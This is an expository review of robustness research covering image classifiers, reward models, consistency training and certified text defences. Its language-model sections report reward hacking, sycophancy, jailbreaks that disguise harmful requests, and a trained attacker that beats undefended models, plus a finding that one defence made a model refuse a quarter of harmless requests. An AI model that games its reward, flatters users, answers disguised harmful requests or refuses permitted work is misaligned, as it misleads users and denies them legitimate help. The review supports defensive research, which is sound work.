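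Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. Ten were trained against perturbations with a Euclidean limit and ten against perturbations with a limit on each pixel. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class, and the difference in accuracy measures reliance on background. This difference was larger than in ordinary models for nine of the ten classifiers trained with the Euclidean limit, but for only five of the ten trained with the limit on each pixel. For one network trained against large Euclidean perturbations, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the same network with ordinary training.

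Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, which could by itself lower a model's scores on other tests. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of harder images. On images with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, the adversarially trained models lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so this test alone does not isolate the effect of the background.

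Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious correlation can make a model more robust. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The stronger the link between tint and class, the higher the accuracy under attack, which rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 of the brightness range, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so an attack within that limit could not have removed it. The test images had the same link between tint and class. If the link had been reversed, the tint would have caused errors even without an attack.

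Spurious features could still cause vulnerability in some cases despite these results, and Moayeri and colleagues note that the spurious features they studied may differ from the imperceptible ones in earlier arguments. A pixel attack depends on whether a small perturbation can change a feature that the network uses. Training against such attacks therefore discourages the network from using spurious features that are easy to change, such as a faint texture, but can encourage it to use ones that are hard to change, such as a green background.

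### When perturbations reduce the reliance

The mixed results for limits on each pixel suggest that such training sometimes helps. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out when it helps in a simplified setting in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They fit a linear classifier to the data, use it to perturb every training example, and then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature has no predictive value in them.

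Suppose the core feature is centred on $+\mu_1$ for one label and $-\mu_1$ for the other. The spurious feature is centred on $+\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$, and its sign matches the label in a share $\zeta$ of the examples. Both have the same amount of random noise, so a larger $\mu$ makes a feature easier to read. Averaged over the examples, the core feature points towards the correct label with strength $\mu_1$ and the spurious one with strength $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. A perturbation with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each feature moves both towards the wrong label and lowers both strengths by $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, the relative weight on the spurious feature changes in proportion to the ratio of these strengths. With $\varepsilon=0.1$:

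| Case | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\zeta$ | Core strength | Spurious strength | Ratio of spurious to core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Strong correlation, spurious feature easier to read | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 1.80 → 1.89 |
| Strong correlation, core feature easier to read | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.45 → 0.42 |

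Reducing both signals equally does more damage to the weaker one. The perturbation therefore makes the model rely less on the spurious feature when that feature is the weaker signal, either because it often disagrees with the label or because the core feature is easier to detect. When the spurious feature is the stronger signal, the model relies on it more.

A Euclidean limit works differently because the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In the first case, a perturbation of comparable total size lowers the core strength by 14% and the spurious strength by only 7.5%, so the ratio of spurious to core strength rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Wang and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from Euclidean perturbations, but they did find one, under the conditions in the table, from perturbations with a limit on each feature. Their simulations showed the same pattern for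 ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step.

All their data were artificial. The result explains why experiments can disagree, but it does not yet predict what will happen on a particular dataset, because it is hard to measure whether the bird in a photograph or the lake behind it is easier for a network to read.

### The size of the gains and the need for tailored attacks

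The next table shows how much accuracy each method added under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each row compares networks of the same type.

| Causal method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv, added to standard adversarial training | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| CausalAdv, added to TRADES | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Retina-like masks, added to standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 54.2% |
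| HICAT, small network | 48.2% | 50.3% |

The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the leaderboard scored 75.28% under the same limit. Much of the difference comes from larger networks and additional training images, both of which could be combined with a causal method. Increasing the number of generated training images from 5,000 to 200,000 raised HICAT's score from 55.4% to 61.3%, a larger gain than any of its causal components produced.

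With 200,000 generated images and a much larger network, HICAT reached 62.2%. Luo and colleagues present this as equal to the result of *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which used 100 million images and twenty times as many passes over the data. But CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a web page of benchmark results, lists 66.1% for that method and 71.1% for a later one, both with the same type of network. HICAT may therefore be well behind earlier methods with networks of that size.

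Even a good AutoAttack score can overestimate robustness. A defence may make gradients uninformative, for example by randomly changing the input, so that a gradient-based attack fails even though a successful perturbation exists. AutoAttack includes attacks that avoid some of these problems, but it is a fixed collection that isn't tailored to any particular defence. An *adaptive attack* is one that the evaluator designs after studying the defence. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts adaptive attacks as a complement. It also restricts defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying, because these often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

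An adaptive attack has to target the part of the defence that affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues designed one against CausalAdv by adding their own training loss to the attacker's objective. It lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 51.7%, which they took as evidence of genuine robustness. But the second classifier, $g$, plays no part in the final prediction, so an attacker who also tries to fool it wastes some of the effort. An ordinary attack with 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.1%, which shows that 20 steps had not found the worst case.

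CausalAdv and HICAT change only the training and produce an ordinary network, so hidden obstacles to an attack are less likely. The retina-like masks alter the image before the network classifies it, so they need closer scrutiny. Under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, the masked model without adversarial training fell only from 86.9% to 82.5% accuracy, while the adversarially trained model fell from 83.9% to 55.5%. The adversarially trained model had trained against a different kind of perturbation, which explains some of the difference. Tang and colleagues also ran several standard checks, including attacks with many more steps and much larger perturbations. But they count AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, although it contains nothing specific to their masks. A stricter test would optimise one perturbation against all nine mask positions at once.

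## Language models and reward models

A formula can rotate a photograph, but no formula can make an answer shorter, more polite or less accurate while leaving the rest unchanged. For text, researchers therefore use another language model as the generator and instruct it to change only one property. Veitch and colleagues used the causal direction to work out which statistical independence to enforce, but researchers who have both versions of the same text do not need to do this.

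The rewriter usually changes more than it should. For example, it may make the text more formal or drop its HTML tags. *RATE* (2024), which measures how much a property such as length affects a reward model's scores, addresses this by rewriting twice. A language model shortens a long answer, then lengthens the short version. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than the short one with the original, cancels any changes they share. The two comparisons gave significantly different estimates, so the unintended changes are large enough to matter. Rewriting twice can't cancel changes that occur in only one direction, such as new claims that the rewriter adds whenever it lengthens a text.

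### Causal rubrics for reward models

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other language models. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers are usually longer, it may learn to reward length. When a reward model gives high scores for the wrong reasons, such as length, the language model trained on those scores learns to exploit the error, which is called *reward hacking*.

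Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address this with a method called Crome. The methods described so far mostly start from a named nuisance factor. Crome starts from the content factors, because an answer has many nuisance factors and nobody has a full list of them. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. Crome then adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

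- In a *causal pair*, the language model has improved a poor answer or worsened a good one in a single attribute. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a *tie pair*, two answers to one question appear under an unrelated question. Neither is any use there, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

Let $\Delta$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, with the better answer first if there is one, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts this difference into a probability that the first is better. The loss is

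$$-\sum_{\text{preference pairs}}\ln\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tie pairs}}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The preference pairs include the original data and the causal pairs. The published formula has an extra minus sign before the second sum. This must be a mistake, because it would reward large score differences between tied answers. Without it, a tie pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so the second sum penalizes differences between the scores of tied answers.

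Crome prepares its pairs in advance instead of searching for them during training. It keeps those on which a reward model trained on the original data is wrong or unsure. This filter selects hard examples, but only once and for a different model from the one being trained. If training fixes one weakness and exposes another, Crome adds no new pairs to correct the new one.

The table compares three reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. Each reads two answers together and picks the better one. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better answer. reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should preserve meaning, such as typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant comments in code.

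| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| New pairs from the training collection | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome's advantage appears only on data unlike the training collection, as one would expect if it had removed some spurious correlations. The gain was smaller for reward models that score each answer separately, which averaged 85.5% on RewardBench with Crome and 83.5% with RRM. As with images, the gain also depends on the quality of the generator. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the rewriter, the lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

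None of these scores measures robust accuracy, but another experiment comes closer. A language model wrote $N$ answers to each question, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. This works like a worst-of-$k$ search against the reward model, since a larger $N$ makes it more likely that some answer scores well for a bad reason. On a set of harmful requests, safety declined with both reward models as $N$ grew, but less with Crome than with RRM. Between $N = 2$ and $N = 32$, the share of requests the chosen answer complied with rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM.

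### When changing one attribute moves another

Srivastava and colleagues also trained reward models on causal pairs without tie pairs. Every version with tie pairs did better.

Text attributes are entangled. Making an answer clearer usually changes its length too, so a pair meant to teach clarity also teaches something about length. Conversely, a paraphrase meant to change only a nuisance factor such as style may drop a qualification that made the answer accurate, which makes the label "tie" wrong.

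Unrelated questions avoid both problems because they require no further rewriting. Suppose one explanation of photosynthesis is clear and short and another is muddled and long. Neither answers a question about tax law, so the pair is treated as a tie for that question, and the reward model learns not to reward the difference in length. These tie pairs gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, better results came from pairs in which the language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keeps the worse answer's style.

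Tie pairs under unrelated questions still leave a loophole. A reward model could reward length only when an answer addresses the question. It would then score every tie pair correctly but still be biased toward length on real questions. The benchmark results suggest that reward models don't only do this, but nothing in the training rules it out.

The theory behind Crome does not cover entanglement either. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified reward model, that the error with a given number of causal pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of nuisance factors. The proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one content factor and that content factors do not influence nuisance factors. The second assumption fails for clarity and length, because clarity affects length.

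### Reward models with a search, or without rewriting

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses an inner search that trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. This search can find weaknesses that nobody listed in advance. However, it doesn't hold the content fixed while varying one factor, and it uses the second reward model's low score in place of a correct label.

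Other methods change the reward model's internal representation without rewriting any text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features. The resulting reward model's average scores barely varied with answer length, and planting flattering phrases in the training data lowered its accuracy by less than two points. A simpler approach removes a single direction from the representation, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that it works inconsistently. In one reward model, wrong suggestions overturned 50.0% of correct judgements on general-knowledge questions, and removing the direction for agreement with the user lowered this rate to 36.2%. On school mathematics, the same change raised the rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

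### Training a model to ignore part of the prompt

Language models often give a wrong answer because the user has suggested it, a fault called *sycophancy*. The generator can be simple here, because adding "I think the answer is B" to a prompt leaves the question unchanged, and the prompts with and without that sentence differ only in the suggestion. The difficulty is covering the countless ways to word a suggestion and the many places to put it.

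Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on such pairs in two ways. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced, records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the changed prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the network's internal activations $h$ instead:

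$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{changed}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

The average is over the layers $l$ and the positions $t$ in the text that the two prompts share after the insertion. The parameters before training, $\theta_0$, stay fixed. Both methods are consistency penalties with a fixed target, so a model can't satisfy them by giving the same answer to every question.

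They applied the same idea to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. The clean prompt is the undisguised request, which the model refuses.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B, before | ACT | BCT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy without a suggestion | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
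| Answers disguised harmful requests | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on Gemini, but the model also refused a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

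Neither method runs an inner adversarial search. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues also filtered the pairs only once, keeping those on which the model, before this training, refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They consider having no adversarial loop an advantage over latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the activations.

Because the target is fixed, consistency training also spreads whatever the model already does. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models specific faults and applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased.

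A model can also meet a consistency goal through an unwanted shortcut. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for treating opposing political requests alike. When the reward covered only tone, the model became uniformly cautious and evasive. When it covered only helpfulness, the model argued uncritically for whatever position the prompt requested. Training on both goals prevented both shortcuts.

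### What prepared prompts miss

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on the same data: BCT, ACT, one that matches attention patterns (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026), and one that matches how often the model gives the suggested answer (*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, 2026). In every training prompt, the suggestion came before the question.

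When the suggestion was in the same place in testing as in training, each method removed 80% to 100% of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. When it came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method removed only 14% to 28%. An inner search over just four positions would have found this weakness during training. BCT trained with suggestions at random positions also worked at the end of the prompt, but on Llama 3.1 8B it was only half as effective at the front.

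The training seems to weaken the mechanism behind sycophancy without removing it. In an earlier study, Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads that carry a suggestion to the answer. After consistency training, they reset them to the values those heads had when the prompt contained no suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%.

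Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A better search would not fix this, because all four objectives reward ignoring the suggestion, whether or not it is right. If users are usually right, treating their opinion as a nuisance factor throws away useful evidence. Changing BCT's targets to depend on whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened the training without making it selective.

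In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers instead of consistent ones. They added claims about what most people choose and made them right half the time, so that with two options the claims carry no information about the answer. On test questions with misleading claims, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. It also became more resistant to distracting text, which was absent from its training. However, on validation questions the trained model scored 80.8% without a claim, 78.3% with a correct one and 68.7% with a wrong one, so it no longer benefited from correct claims but was still misled by wrong ones. The method draws its claims at random and does not search for the most misleading wording.

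Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, update part of the training material as the model changes. At each step the model writes a new answer $y$ to the changed prompt $\tilde x$, and a frozen copy evaluates that answer given the clean prompt $x$. Training reduces the difference for each word or word fragment $y_t$:

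$$\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\ln\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

The answers therefore reflect the model's current mistakes, but the prompts stay fixed. Averaged over three models, the rate of sycophantic answers was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% with this method.

Han and colleagues used a search only for testing, training a separate attacking model against each defended model. The undefended models failed 32% to 38% of the time on a fixed set of jailbreaks but about 97% of the time against the trained attacker, so the fixed set greatly underestimated their weakness. The attacker succeeded in only 12% and 4% of cases against two Qwen3 models trained with BCT, and in 0% and 1% against those trained with the new method. The size of the new method's advantage is uncertain because the abstract gives BCT a worse average than the results section does. Training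 on prepared pairs was enough to resist this attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed training budget, but a stronger one might still succeed.

### Word substitutions and causal smoothing

Replacing words with near-synonyms is one of the few changes to text that a program can list completely, but the list is too long to search exhaustively. If each of 100 words has four substitutes, there are $5^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{70}$. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to this problem by replacing words at random.

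Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, add the noise to an internal representation instead. Their method, CISS, has three steps:

1. A small encoder $s$ turns the text into a list of numbers. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each number over all the listed substitutions, and from these an upper bound $\hat R$ on how far any substitution can move the representation.
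2. The program adds Gaussian noise to the representation many times and passes each copy to the language model BERT. The share of copies that receive the leading answer gives a certified radius $R$, as in smoothing for images.
3. If $\hat R\le R$, no combination of listed substitutions can change the answer.

For example, $R$ is about 1.64 when the noise level is 1 and the leading answer appears in 95% of the copies. Training adds the penalty $\max(0,\hat R-R+m)$ to the ordinary loss, where $m$ is a safety margin. The bound covers every listed version, so CISS can use it in place of the inner search without missing any. However, the bound may be too pessimistic. It loosens quickly as a network gets deeper, so Zhao and colleagues apply it only to the small encoder.

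They tested the method on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, where the task is to recognise whether a review is positive. The attack in the last two columns searches for the worst substitutions.

| Method | Yelp, certified | IMDB, certified | Yelp, under attack | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | – | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| SAFER | 80.6% | 69.2% | 80.6% | 69.2% |
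| Interval bounds alone, shallow network | 83.8% | 68.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CISS | 90.6% | 76.5% | 91.7% | 78.3% |

CISS's accuracy under attack is only slightly above its certified accuracy, so the bound is fairly tight. When the attack also rearranged sentences, which the training had not covered, CISS's accuracy was 80.7% on Yelp and 74.4% on IMDB, about seven points above the best competing method on each dataset. However, no certificate covers such changes.

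Zhao and colleagues explain the method causally. In their account, professional reviewers use more jargon and tend to be stricter, so a model may learn to treat jargon as a sign of a bad review. Averaging over the noise is meant to average out such differences in style. But the noise is the same in every direction of the representation and is not linked to jargon or any other named factor. The certificate depends only on the two radii, so it would hold even if the causal explanation were wrong.

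## Perturbations that change the correct answer

A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a 20° rotation, but after a 180° rotation it looks like a 9. Training a classifier to ignore small rotations therefore prevents mistakes, but a classifier trained to ignore all rotations must label the upside-down 6 as a 6, along with any 9 that looks the same. Keeping the same prediction when the correct label has changed is called *over-invariance*.

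Ordinary robustness tests can't detect when a classifier ignores a change that alters the correct answer, because robust accuracy compares every prediction with the label of the original image. If the adversarial search turns a 6 upside down, the test counts "6" as correct and "9" as a mistake. On a dataset with 6s but no 9s, a classifier that ignores all rotation could reach a robust accuracy of 100% and still misread every 9 in later use.

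### When the safe range differs between inputs

*Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) rotated handwritten 6s to random angles and labelled each image 6 if it was within 90° of upright and 9 otherwise. A network with full rotation symmetry built in scored 50%, because it gives the same answer at every angle, and each label is correct for half of the angles. A version that could learn the range of rotations its symmetry should cover scored 100%.

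One learned range was enough there because every image started as a 6. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) added 7s, which stay 7s at any angle. A single range of 90° either way would miss upside-down 7s, while the full circle would confuse 6s with 9s. The paper's network therefore estimates a separate range for each image. A penalty pulls every range towards the full circle, and the classification loss narrows it where full invariance causes mistakes. After training, the network classified 6s as 6s up to about 90° either way and recognised 7s at every angle.

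The same can be true of colour. Shifting the hue of a Barberton daisy by a sixth of the colour wheel makes it look like an Osteospermum in one direction and a sunflower in the other, but a snapdragon is recognisable in any colour. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, separate ranges gave 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for a network with built-in hue symmetry and 67.2% for one that learned shared ranges. These gains are small, and training was unstable for the network with shared ranges, so sharing may not explain all of its deficit.

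A single perturbation range for all inputs can be too wide for some and too narrow for others. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), the training data contained 6s and 9s rotated by up to 45° and all other digits rotated by any angle. When a method learned one range for the whole dataset, the result was about 120° in either direction.

Even images with the same label may need different perturbation ranges. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) uses the task of classifying pictures of cartoon figures, tilted by up to 45°, as upright or upside down. An upright figure tilted 40° to the right crosses the 90° boundary between the labels after another 50° to the right, but only after 130° to the left. A symmetric range shared by all pictures can therefore extend at most 45° in each direction without changing any picture's correct label. The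 paper's method learned a separate range for each picture that reached almost to the boundary.

The safe range also depends on the source of the images. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) notes that rotated 6s and 9s are usually indistinguishable in photographs of house numbers, unlike in handwriting. A method can learn the boundary only from data that reveal it. If Kim and colleagues' training set had contained no images labelled 9, the penalty would have widened the range for 6s towards the full circle, and no classification error would have narrowed it again.

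### How a network can ignore the content

Over-invariance also arises without robustness training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the image exactly from that list. The first numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and converted the result back into an image.

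The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first photograph. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on a standard network, so the special architecture is not the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual classification loss, which rewards a network for extracting enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using the rest.

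One experiment added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. A standard network made no errors on the training data, but had an error rate of 73.8% when the pixel was removed. It had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit's shape.

Their remedy reverses the setup of the rival network described earlier. The rival learns to predict the *label* from the numbers that the classifier ignores, and the main network trains to make that prediction fail, so that evidence about the label ends up in the class scores. This lowered the error in two tests, though it was still high in both. On digits without the telltale pixel, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. When background textures revealed the label in training but were random in the test, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%.

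Robustness to pixel changes can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. Most small changes in brightness then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust to them. But this step can also make an image that people read as a 4 identical to an image of a 1, if the extra strokes of the 4 are just too faint to count as white.

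### Label changes within a pixel limit

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this work and separated two kinds of failure. Let $f$ be the classifier and $O(x)$ the true label, which in practice is the label people give. $O$ can also return $\bot$, meaning that the image shows no recognisable digit. Starting from a correctly classified image $x$, an attacker looks for an image $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$:

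$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{invariance: } f(x^*)=f(x),\quad O(x^*)\notin\{O(x),\bot\},\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

The sensitivity definition is standard for pixel attacks and assumes that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the true label. The invariance definition covers the cases where this assumption fails. It also needs the distance limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace the image with any other digit that the classifier misreads as the original digit.

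Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label. A classifier trained only on changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may still fail on larger changes that people consider harmless. Training on changes larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ teaches the classifier to give the old label to images whose true label has changed. For example, a few bright strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, while a faint haze over the whole image may be a larger change by the same measure and leave it a 3.

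To make label-changing images, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched for a close match among training images with other labels, which they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized to improve the fit. One version of the attack then minimized the number of changed pixels by dividing the differing pixels into groups and keeping only the groups needed to produce a convincing new digit. It changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784. Another version moved every pixel towards the new digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range. The attack doesn't use the classifier, so the same images can test any model.

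One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand for each type of limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on the same new digit. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images.

The last three columns below show how often each classifier agreed with people on the automated images that people had relabelled. The adversarially trained model was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3. Binary-ABS is a defence that works with black-and-white versions of the digits.

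| Change to the digit | People changed the label | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% | – | – | – |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% | – | – | – |

The 55% figure may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves 48 where they agreed on a different label. The 2019 paper gives 48 in its text and 55 in its table.

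Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% for pixel changes of up to 0.4 when the original labels count as correct, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the images within that limit that successfully changed the human label. The ordinary model also failed on about half of these images, so adversarial training did not cause all the errors. The trend across models is better evidence, because these images are unusual and there are only a few dozen in each group. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against increasingly large pixel changes, agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even training against small changes made a model worse than an undefended one on label-changing images outside the training limit.

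They also tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% for pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, it returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. People had kept the original label, or failed to agree on a new one, for the same percentages of the two sets, so the model did about as well as a program that always repeats the original label. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed a constant answer over a region in which the right answer changes.

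A limit of 0.4 is very large compared with the usual benchmark limit for colour photographs, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes not far above 8/255 can alter the correct answer. A change of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Some defences have aimed to resist changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

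### Why a better distance measure is hard to build

One might hope to avoid the trade-off by replacing pixel distance with a measure closer to human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true labels if, for every image $x$,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever } O(x_1)=O(x)\text{ and }O(x_2)\neq O(x).$$

A distance is aligned with the true labels if, for every image $x$, all images with the same label as $x$ are closer to it than any image with a different label. Constructing such a distance is provably as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. In digit classification, an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit are enough to classify every image, because the nearest of the ten examples always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance between two images to 0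 when they have the same label and 1 when they don't.

The proof rules out an easy way to achieve perfect alignment, but adversarial training does not require perfect alignment. It needs only a set of changes to each image that preserve the correct label, and these changes need not produce every image of the same class. We can tell without a perfect classifier that changing each pixel by 1/255 will not turn a clear 3 into an 8. With a limit this small, however, larger changes that also preserve the label can still fool the model.

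### How much a named factor helps

A perturbation set built from a causal factor groups images by how they are generated rather than by pixel distance. The set for colour contains the same handwritten digit in red, green and blue, even though these images have very different pixel values. It excludes images in which a few extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The designer can build the set without a classifier because the same recolouring formula applies to every digit.

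The proof about distances does not apply to such a set. Knowing that every colour version of one handwritten 6 has the same label doesn't establish what that label is or that another person's 6 shares it. One example of each digit would therefore be enough to classify the rest only if the designer could list so many nuisance factors that changing them could turn any 6 into any other 6. Colour invariance requires much less knowledge than perfect classification does.

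Part of the difficulty returns when a factor is harmless only within a range. For rotation, the counterpart of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is the smallest turn that changes the label, which is about 90° for an upright 6 and does not exist for a 7. Giving each image its widest safe range requires knowing whether it shows a 6 or a 7, which is the original classification task.

The problem is still easier for rotations than for pixel changes. People can check a series of angles, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but not every direction in a space of 784 pixel values. If the images start close to upright, a designer can also choose one range for all digits, such as 30° either way. This range leaves out larger rotations of the 7, but it does not turn a 6 into a 9.

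These advantages are lost when the generator also changes the content, as it did in the mislabelled pictures that Gokhale and colleagues' search produced.

### Training against both kinds of failure

A classifier can become robust to label-changing perturbations and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how people collect data. The true label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which equals $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. Another feature, $x_2$, equals $+1$ or $-1$. It is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large, but it nearly always matches the label in the collected data because people have selected and cleaned the examples.

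Suppose $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, and an attacker lowers each by 0.6. Then $x_1$ becomes $-0.1$, which changes the true label, but $x_2$ is still positive at 0.4, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ keeps its answer. For changes of up to 0.99, this classifier has high robust accuracy when measured against the original labels, yet an attacker can make it disagree with the true label every time. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like $x_2$. It helps to identify 8s and withstands changes of 0.4, although a bright, thick digit need not be an 8.

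The proposed remedy is to vary features known to be irrelevant. Randomizing $x_2$ during training leaves $x_1$ as the only predictor of the label. No accurate classifier can then withstand changes larger than 0.5, so a limit that is too high shows up as poor robust accuracy during training.

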